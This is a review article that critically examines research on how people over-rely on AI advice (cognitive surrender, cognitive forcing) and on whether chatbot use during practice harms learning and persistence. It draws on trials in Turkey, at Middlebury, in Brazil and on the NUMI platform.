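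The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, appeared next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases. People could consult it as often as they liked, and they typed in their final answers themselves.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Study 3 tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Everyone in Study 3 also did one puzzle without AI for comparison.

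| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The accuracy figures cover everyone who had the chatbot, including people who ignored it. The follow rates cover only the puzzles on which people consulted it, which were a little over half of the puzzles in Study 1. People who consulted it there rejected only about one wrong answer in five. Rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, but people still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

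Study 2 gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, their accuracy was 32.6 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for people with no time limit. Among people under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71.3 percent when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Their average was about 42 percent, well above the 32.6 percent without AI. But these people had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

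In all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the pooled results, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

### Whether this is cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave found people adopting an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny, which they call cognitive surrender. In *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one part of the work while the person keeps reasoning. Shaw and Nave also distinguish it from automation bias, which they regard as a matter of specific errors, and describe surrender as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. They propose that AI now works as a third system of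 thought alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation.

The experiments clearly show that people accept wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence about what people were thinking. In the pooled results, people followed 73.2 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, and Shaw and Nave classed all these cases as surrender. That category would include both someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing and someone who pasted in the answer unread.

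Without people's first answers, we also can't tell exactly how many of those who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would have been wrong anyway. Many would have been, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answers that people tend to give by themselves. The figures from Study 1 allow a rough estimate. Wrong answers from the chatbot reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8 to 31.5 percent. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8 percent of the puzzles where its answer was wrong and followed it on 79.8 percent of those, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42 percent of all such puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on people who ignored it, then only about a third of the wrong answers people followed (14.3 ÷ 42) replaced an answer that would have been correct.

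Shaw and Nave measure cognitive surrender by the gap between people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, which was 39.5 points in Study 1. But someone who used the chatbot perfectly would have had a larger gap, about 54 points. She would have got every puzzle right when the AI was right and 45.8 percent right when it was wrong, the same as people working without AI. Better evidence of over-reliance is that people's accuracy fell below 45.8 percent when the AI was wrong.

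It's also unclear whether a third system of thought is needed to explain these results. Shaw and Nave expected feedback to help separate surrender from an ordinary rule of thumb such as "the chatbot is usually right", because people should drop the rule once they see it fail. Many people became more selective after feedback. The accuracy gap stayed large, but a large gap isn't evidence that people had stopped thinking, as the perfect user shows. Automation bias could explain much of the same behaviour.

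### Is following the AI rational?

People often rely on advisers who are usually right, and it would be odd to call them irrational whenever the adviser makes a mistake. The chatbot in Study 1 was right only about half the time, yet people who had it did better on average than people without it. Their accuracy was about 51 percent, midway between 71.0 percent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, compared with 45.8 percent for people without it. If people responded to the chatbot the same way however accurate it was, having it would have raised their average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time.

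Someone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored about 50 percent, still better than the average person working alone. Shaw and Nave don't claim otherwise, and the article from Wharton Executive Education acknowledges that deferring to AI may be entirely rational when it is more accurate than people.

So the average person with the chatbot wasn't worse off, but could have done much better. In the Wharton article, Nave suggests that a good AI system should help people when it is right and do them no harm when it is wrong. If wrong answers had done no harm in Study 1, average accuracy would have been about 58 percent (halfway between 71.0 and 45.8). A person who also accepted every right answer would have scored about 73 percent. By Guo and colleagues' standard, participants could have gained about 23 points over blind copying, but they gained about one point.

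People can't be expected to get all 23, because that would take perfect judgement about which answers to believe. But these puzzles are easy to check. If the ball costs ten cents, then the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is ten cents too much. People can also do better, as Study 3 showed. Those given rewards and feedback rejected more wrong answers and followed slightly more right ones. If they had only become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more right answers too.

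This part of the criticism still holds despite the objection. Participants could have caught more of the errors with a little effort, but many didn't make that effort until they had a reason to. They failed more at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones than at distrusting AI. The experiment was partly responsible, because people who had used ChatGPT before had good reason to expect it to get short puzzles right more than half the time.

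Effort also reduced the benefit of having the chatbot. In Study 3, people without rewards or feedback averaged 49.6 percent with AI and 42.4 percent without it. Those with rewards and feedback averaged 63.3 percent with AI and 64.2 percent without it. The figures without AI are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without it, but they suggest that a chatbot that is wrong half the time does little to help people who are trying hard.

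### Getting people to think first

The evidence is mixed on whether having the AI explain its answers helps people catch errors. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's verdict on a hotel review, relative AI reliance rose from 30 to 39 percent and relative self-reliance hardly changed. The explanations helped people accept right advice but didn't help them resist wrong advice.

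Other kinds of explanation may make people worse at resisting wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, though the size of the effect was very uncertain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

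Chatbots usually explain their answers in fluent prose, which may be especially persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe them if they seem plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, because people who are about to dismiss good advice benefit more from them.

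Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected the problem was that people weren't thinking about the explanations at all. They tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision to make them think. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar but healthier. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. The others used one of three forcing designs, which made them choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

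When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. With a forcing design, people followed it 48 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. People with no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably from one another, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first works better than simply waiting.

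Forcing didn't improve accuracy overall. People chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. The fall was about five points, from 72 to 67 percent, according to a rough calculation from Buçinca and colleagues' averages.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's relied on the AI to a more appropriate degree overall, but they were slightly worse at telling when it was more likely than they were to be right.

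People also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was greater for the half of participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking. The share of wrong suggestions they followed fell from 77 to 57 percent. In the other half it fell from 50 to 37 percent, which could have been chance. Without forcing, both halves found the right ingredient less than a tenth of the time when the AI was wrong. The people who enjoyed thinking less followed fewer wrong suggestions but made more mistakes of their own, so their lower starting rate doesn't mean they had better judgement.

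### When errors are rare

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong a quarter to half of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. People working alone were right 91 percent of the time on the 136 original questions, which the researchers used to develop the rest.

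The researchers deliberately kept questions that earlier models had got wrong, so these aren't error rates for everyday use. But they show how strong the case for deferring to AI has become. If an AI is right 97 percent of the time, a person has to judge correctly when to override it, which is much harder when errors are rare.

Suppose someone asks such an AI 1,000 questions and rejects its answers at the same rates as the people in Study 3 who had rewards and feedback. Those people rejected 42.3 percent of wrong answers and 7.8 percent of right ones, so this person would reject about 13 of the 30 wrong answers and about 76 of the 970 right ones. Even if they replaced all 13 wrong answers with correct ones, they would finish with about 907 correct answers, while someone who copied everything would have 970. People would probably challenge a reliable AI less often than this, but they would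 still need to be very selective for their overrides to help.

The same problem affects cognitive forcing. If the rough figures from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment held elsewhere, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that was wrong 3 percent of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

Some mistakes are worse than others, but counting correct answers treats them all the same. If the 1,000 questions were medical scans and every wrong answer was an overlooked tumour, a doctor might gladly order 76 unnecessary second scans to catch 13 tumours. Guo and colleagues' method can account for this because it scores decisions by their payoffs. A programmer might reasonably accept an AI's answer about the colour of a button but check its answer about how the program stores passwords, even if both are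 equally likely to be right.

Knowing where AI models make errors would help users decide what to check. Kelly and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, especially from miscounting objects or misjudging positions and directions. The types of question that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. People who check can often spot such mistakes at a glance, but they can't judge an answer's reliability by how hard the question seems. After watching an AI solve a difficult logic problem, a user may see no reason to check whether it has counted the objects in an image correctly.

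Some of the errors resemble the traps in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed a key detail. A user who also remembers the original riddle is likely to find that answer convincing.

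Other ways of checking have limits too. Asking the same question again would reveal some errors, but about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions they got wrong on all six tries. Asking a different model isn't a fully independent check, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The models also usually expressed no doubt when they were wrong. Anthropic's models hedged on 39 percent of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14 percent and OpenAI's on 7 percent. Kelly and colleagues didn't record how often right answers contained hedges, so we can't tell from these figures whether a hedge is a useful warning.

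Rare errors also make over-reliance harder to measure. If an AI is wrong 3 percent of the time, about four in five people who ask it seven questions will see no wrong answers. To study how people respond to errors, researchers must either follow each person over hundreds of questions or plant extra errors, as Shaw and Nave did. But people who see the extra errors may learn that the AI is unreliable and check it more than they would at home.

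As a compromise, Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision. A system would have to predict those cases, which may be difficult. Kelly and colleagues tested each model on sets of four closely related questions. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a set, it had usually answered the other three correctly on every try.

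## Doing better with help and learning less

Even an AI that never made a mistake could leave people less able to do things for themselves. When it does part of a task, the user gets no practice at that part. Their skill at it then develops more slowly, or may fade if they already had it.

Researchers test this explanation, known as lost practice, by giving some people AI while they practise and then testing everyone without it. Some of these trials found that AI harmed learning, while others found that it helped or made little difference.

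### Which practice is lost

Suppose a novice programmer writes a program that lists customers by birthday, and it puts 10 May before 2 May. The computer is sorting the dates as text, one character at a time, but she doesn't know that. She could search the web for an answer or ask a chatbot to fix the code.

Bloom's revised taxonomy, which teachers often use to plan lessons and tests, sorts mental operations into six levels, from remembering to creating. It helps show what she would practise in each case.

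| Level | If she searches the web | If she asks a chatbot for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalls the terms she needs to search for | Pastes in her code and says what went wrong |
| Understand | Reads about how computers sort text | Can read the chatbot's explanation or skip it |
| Apply | Adapts someone else's example to her program | The chatbot does this |
| Analyse | Works out which of several discussions describes her problem | The chatbot does this |
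| Evaluate | Compares the suggested solutions and tests one | Can test the new code or trust it |
| Create | Writes the corrected part of the program | The chatbot does this |

With the chatbot, she loses practice at applying, analysing and creating, but she can still choose to understand and evaluate the result. That choice separated the best and worst learners in the Trio trial, some of whom had begun with the same request. Searching doesn't guarantee practice either, since she might find the exact code on a forum and paste it in.

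Students seem to delegate higher-order thinking to AI the most. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations, in which students delegated creating (39.8 percent) and analysing (30.2 percent) far more than lower-order tasks. But the analysis didn't measure what students learned. A student who asks for an essay may already write well, or may go on to examine it critically.

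### A thousand students and two chatbots

The best-known trial of whether students learn less when AI replaces practice took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly 1,000 students to use one of two maths chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4, or no chatbot.

About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

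The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a plain chatbot instructed to tutor the student through the problem and do as the student asked.

The third group had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had much longer hidden instructions. For each problem, teachers had supplied the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The chatbot had instructions to ask for the student's own work before helping, to start by giving as little information as possible and never to give the full solution. In one problem, students had to find the equation of a line parallel to another. If a student hadn't started, GPT Tutor was supposed to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

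Compared with the control group, practice grades were 48 percent higher with GPT Base and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind these percentages:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
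|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the two AI groups allow for differences such as earlier grades. The 17 percent fall is a loss of 5.4 points from a low starting score, or about 0.19 standard deviations. That is a small effect by the usual convention, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to ten.

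GPT Base also gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times. Its students might therefore have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it, rather than because they had practiced less on their own.

Bastani and colleagues think copying is the better explanation. When GPT Base tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students scored lower on that problem, but they didn't do detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although students who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly tried problems themselves or asked for help with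 them.

This evidence fits well with the explanation that students learned less because they practised less, but it doesn't show which safeguard prevented the harm. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions. Testing a chatbot that gave full, correct solutions would have separated the effects of these two differences. Current models solve school maths problems far more reliably than GPT-4 did, so students who copy from them would probably get higher practice grades without necessarily learning more.

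The students took each exam in the same session as the practice, so the exams measured performance more than lasting learning. The trial can't show whether the gap would have grown or closed by the end of term.

GPT Tutor's results are in some ways more surprising. Its students scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but no better on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both chatbots were helping, and that GPT Tutor was helping enormously.

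### A trial in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with a chatbot that had no safeguards. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They let randomly chosen students use any generative AI and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. The other students could use the web but not AI.

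Everyone then took a five-question test without any help. Students who had earlier had AI access scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The gap was 0.27 standard deviations. About a week later, everyone took an unannounced ten-question test. The students who had had AI access were still 5.1 points ahead, which was also 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the longer test. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as either of these only about one time in 30 or 40.

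These figures come from the July 2026 version of the paper. In the March version, Contractor and Reyes reported gains of 0.25 and 0.27 standard deviations, respectively. Their findings on the essays changed more. In March, they reported that graders preferred the essays students wrote with AI access. In July, they reported little difference in quality between those essays and those written without it, but found that the AI group wrote clearer and more relevant essays a week later, when nobody had AI.

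Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. About 5 percent of students without AI access broke the rules on the first test, and access raised that by 12.6 points. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the first gain. But only about two-thirds of the students with access used their ChatGPT accounts, so the average probably understates the effect on those who did.

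The two groups spent about the same total time on the task, but students with AI access spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching, a shift of about five percentage points. So at least some of the effort they saved on drafting went into learning about the topic. They also enjoyed the task more.

Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to separate students who mainly worked with the AI, such as by asking it to explain concepts, from those who mainly had it do the work. The second group wrote much better essays than the control group while they had AI, but this advantage was gone a week later. Their test scores were still 0.19 standard deviations above the control group's, compared with 0.29 for the students who worked with the AI. Both differences could be due to chance, and students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, there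 is no sign that the students who handed over their writing learned less about the topic than those without AI.

Students with the lowest college grades gained least from access to the tool. Scores rose by only about 0.05 standard deviations in the bottom quarter, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 among the rest. A study can therefore find an average gain even when one group gains almost nothing.

### When students could stop early

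Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that AI will improve learning in general. Their students were in a computer lab with little else to do, whereas many people use AI to finish sooner.

In Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), students could decide how long to study. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to research a topic in AI and prepare a ten-minute presentation. He let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT and told the others to avoid AI. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

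The ChatGPT group had also studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Barcaui estimates that if both groups had studied for equally long, the gap would have been 6.5 points instead of 11. He concludes that ChatGPT harmed retention in some way beyond reducing study time. This conclusion is shaky, because students who choose to study longer may differ in motivation or ability. The adjusted scores are also inconsistent. An adjustment of this kind should move the two groups' averages towards each other by about the same amount, but his moved one by 1 point and the other by 3.5.

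Barcaui also says that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he didn't test anyone when they finished studying. His forgetting curves start both groups at 100 percent, so the ChatGPT group may have forgotten more or learned less in the first place.

Other weaknesses make the size of the effect uncertain. Nobody checked whether the second group avoided AI, though if some used it, the true effect could be larger. More than a quarter of the students never took the test. Each student presented one topic but the test covered all the topics, so scores partly reflect things other than what a student had prepared.

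The students who used ChatGPT saved 2.6 hours, and we don't know what they did with that time. They may even have learned more per hour. With five options per question, guessing would give a score of about 20 percent. If the students would have scored below about 44 percent before they began, the ChatGPT group gained more points per hour than the other group. That wouldn't make ChatGPT a better way to study, because students often learn more in their first hours on a topic than in later ones. But a student who used the saved time for another course might have learned as much overall.

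Larger datasets suggest that students cut back on study when AI can do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve. They scored lower on supervised tests of what they had retained, but higher when unsupervised. Other things changed during those years, so the study doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible. But a general decline in ability would not easily explain both results, because it would have lowered the unsupervised scores too.

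### Tutors that make students do the work

GPT Tutor neither harmed nor improved exam scores. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realized it wouldn't give them the answers. The study tested whether a guarded tutor would do better if students had a reason to use it.

More than 6,000 students aged roughly 11 to 14 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one maths class on a practice platform called NUMI. All of them got short videos, exercises and feedback, and a randomly chosen half also got an AI tutor. The tutor could offer a choice between a correct first step and a common misconception before a student attempted a question, and could go through the problem step by step after a mistake. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution when they made a mistake, so the trial compared AI with another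 form of help.

The researchers also randomly assigned some students to what they call a mastery rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Students who get help with one question under this rule still have to solve the next, so they have more reason to understand the help.

The AI tutor slowed students down but helped them correct their mistakes. Under the mastery rule, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer but took almost three minutes longer. These comparisons cover only students who made mistakes, and the tutor affected which students made them, so they are weaker evidence than the test that followed.

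On that test, a week later, 40.2 percent of students who had both the tutor and the mastery rule correctly answered the question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent of those who had only the rule. If the tutor made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. The tutor had almost no effect on answers to a similar question about a topic the students hadn't practised, which is what we'd expect if the gain came from practice. Without the mastery rule, the tutor had no clear effect on test results.

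The three-point gain is close to the effect of practice alone. The practice session was short, and students who practised an exercise without the tutor or the rule did only about four points better on it than on an exercise they hadn't practised. The larger problem is that the gain is the most favourable of several results and rests on one question per student. A longer trial with a longer test could easily find a larger effect or none.

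The mastery rule had a much clearer effect on practice. Without the tutor, it raised the share of students who got three questions in a row right by 28.7 percentage points, but it didn't improve their test scores a week later. Some students may have reached the target by luck or by getting used to the type of question. A platform that reported how many students had "mastered" the topic would have greatly overstated what they learned.

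Hints can work even when a chatbot writes them with little guidance from teachers. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared maths hints from ChatGPT with hints from human tutors and with no help. People who got ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those without help. Results with the human tutors' hints were not reliably different from those with ChatGPT's. Good hints now seem fairly easy to produce, so getting students to use them may be harder.

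### Help that gives part of the answer

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that it isn't always better for an AI to give away less. In the study, 132 adults tried to work out the order of six objects from a set of logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, then alone again.

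The help came from a simulated assistant that was always right. It showed some people the positions of three objects and others the position of only one. Asking for help slightly reduced a person's score for that puzzle, and everyone saw the full solution before moving on.

People who could get three positions did better than the group without help while they had it, and about as well afterwards. Those who could get only one position did no better with the help and somewhat worse afterwards, though the later difference could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues think the weaker help interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much simpler. If so, a tutor could harm learning by giving away too little as well as too much.

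Stronger and weaker solvers had different results, which the averages don't show. Among weaker solvers, those who had been able to get three positions as help placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute after the help ended, compared with 3.36 for those who had never had help. Stronger solvers did slightly better if they had had help. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, but the pattern resembles the one at Middlebury, where the weakest students gained least.

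People who asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly on average, while people with similar starting scores who had never used help placed 4.99. The frequent help users were also much slower. These differences may reflect lost practice, but Wu and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to ask for help often. People with similar starting scores can still progress at different rates, and those who struggle are more likely to ask for help.

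### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is what students did with the effort they saved. At Middlebury, they had 35 minutes whether or not they used AI, and they put some of the saved effort into reading. Students in the Brazilian trial were free to stop working, and they did. The fourth premise in the argument for concern is that the saved effort doesn't go into something as valuable. This was therefore false at Middlebury and may have been true in Brazil.

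Fixed hours don't guarantee that students use the time well, though. The Turkish students also had a set practice period, but they could copy one answer after another, and they had a reason to because practice grades counted. The NUMI mastery rule changed that incentive, because a student who skipped the thinking on one question would probably get stuck on the next.

Access to complete answers also matters, but it can't fully explain the harm to learning. GPT Base and the ChatGPT account at Middlebury could both do the students' work, but only GPT Base lowered scores. The Turkish students mostly asked for answers, which Liu and colleagues also linked to harm, while the Middlebury students most often asked for explanations. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) reports that being able to copy and paste made programming students more likely to seek solutions and reduced their learning.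 The same chatbot might do less harm if copying from it were less convenient.

The tests also measured different things. In Turkey, GPT Base solved the same kind of maths problem that students later had to solve in the exam. At Middlebury, AI mostly took over drafting, but the tests asked about facts and concepts, which students could learn just as well by reading. Shen and Tamkin's quiz was closer to the Turkish exam, since it asked people to find errors like those they had avoided by using AI.

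If lost practice is the right explanation, people should do worst on whatever the AI did for them. The later essays at Middlebury partly test this. Students who had let AI write an essay for them wrote about as well as the control group a week later. Missing one essay is probably too little lost practice to noticeably affect the writing of someone who has written essays for years. A student who has AI solve the first few problems of a new kind misses a much larger share of their practice.

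This supports a narrow version of the second premise. People who use AI passively don't practice the operations they hand over to it, which can lower their scores on tests that require those operations. It doesn't follow that they learn less about everything else. For example, a student who had AI format her references for a year could lose only her skill at formatting references.

### What the averages count

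Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one average, report large benefits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites one by Deng and colleagues that found an average gain of 0.7 standard deviations from using ChatGPT.

That figure is hard to interpret. *ChatGPT in education* (Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the studies in this meta-analysis define the use of ChatGPT loosely, describe the comparison group poorly and use measures with no clear link to lasting learning. If the ChatGPT group also got better teaching or more feedback, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT, the teaching or the feedback helped.

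Some studies also let people keep the AI during the final test, so their scores measure what they can do with AI. A meta-analysis that counts these scores as learning would find large gains even if nobody had learned anything. By that standard, the 48 percent improvement in practice grades with GPT Base would count as learning.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in research on programming. It combined ten studies of learning, with 1,069 participants in total, and found a small average gain of 0.14, which chance could easily explain. In three of the studies, the AI group could use AI in the exam. Whether a study allowed this explained more of the variation in results than any other factor the researchers examined.

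Studies that find no benefit may also be less likely to get published. In May 2025, a widely cited meta-analysis by Wang and Fan reported substantial benefits from ChatGPT. Within a week, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper almost a year later because of discrepancies in the analysis.

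Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such problems in *LLAMA LIMA*, a mathematics-only meta-analysis that they update every two months and correct as they go. The November 2026 version includes 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average gain of 0.52, with no evidence of publication bias. The gains were larger when AI added to a teacher's instruction than when it replaced it, and larger in group, teacher-led or tutoring settings than when students worked individually. We can therefore infer little from the average about a student working alone at home with a plain chatbot.

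Contractor and Reyes's comparison fits the question of lost practice better because it includes only randomized experiments that gave students AI during a learning task and then tested them without it. Across their own experiment and 13 others, the average gain was 0.18 standard deviations, about a quarter of the figure from Deng and colleagues. The individual results included a loss of 0.19 for GPT Base and a gain of 0.34 for a tutor that drew on the course textbook, so a school using a tool like GPT Base would have little reason to expect the average gain.

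## Giving up sooner when help is withdrawn

Lost practice can explain harm only to the skills that people hand over to AI. Passive use may also make people less willing to keep working on hard problems of any kind, including ones they could solve, because they get used to quick answers.

Either explanation could account for the statistics student who couldn't get started without a chatbot. If he never learned the method, another hour probably wouldn't help him much. If he could work it out but stops after two minutes because it feels hopeless, an extra hour or a small prize might be all he needs. His teacher can't tell which it was from the score, because a blank page gets the same mark in both cases.

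### Why quick answers might make people give up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two ways this could happen. One is that using AI changes how long people expect a task to take. After watching an AI finish several problems in seconds, a person may come to see that speed as normal, so that spending two minutes solving a problem by hand feels like a long time. Each problem she hands over would then make the next one seem more of a chore.

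The other explanation concerns what people know about their own abilities. Someone who gets stuck on a maths problem, keeps going and solves it learns some maths and also learns that she can get through that kind of difficulty. People who always see the answer first don't learn this about themselves, so they may underestimate their chances and give up early. By default, chatbots may give people few opportunities to work through difficulty. *AI Assistants Overassist* found that, in simulated lessons, AI models stepped in earlier and more often than human teachers and tended to give full solutions instead of hints.

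If people give up because their expectations have shifted, they should skip even problems they are sure they can solve, and working alone for a while should help. If they give up because they doubt themselves, solving one hard problem might be enough to restore their confidence. Liu and colleagues measured whether people gave up, but they don't report how hard people expected the problems to be or how confident they felt, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

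### Three experiments

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, which started with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. The researchers randomly chose 191 of them to have an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so these participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

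The AI users then lost access to the assistant, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. The AI users knew they wouldn't have the assistant for some problems, but not when they would lose it. Throughout the experiment, participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could press a button to skip a problem. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

Experiment 2 repeated this with 667 people and a better design. In Experiment 3, 201 people answered five reading questions with or without AI, and then three more alone. For one question, they read two short texts about whether video game tournaments are a sport and chose how the second author would respond to the first.

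| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the percentages are for the three final problems and come from the version of 13 October 2026. Liu and colleagues' project page has slightly different figures, taken from an earlier version.

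The results of Experiment 1 look the most dramatic but are the least reliable. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They also dropped anyone who failed an attention check. But people with AI could meet the fractions requirement by asking it for the answers. The two rules removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept many weak students like those removed from the other group.

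Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the gap. It could even explain the whole gap. If everyone they excluded had scored zero on the final problems, the averages with those people included would have been about 55 percent for the AI group and 54 percent for the others. Some of those people would surely have solved a problem or two, but probably not many. The rule could also have distorted the skip rates. It would have excluded a bored person without AI who skipped nearly everything, while an equally bored person with AI could have stayed in the analysis by copying.

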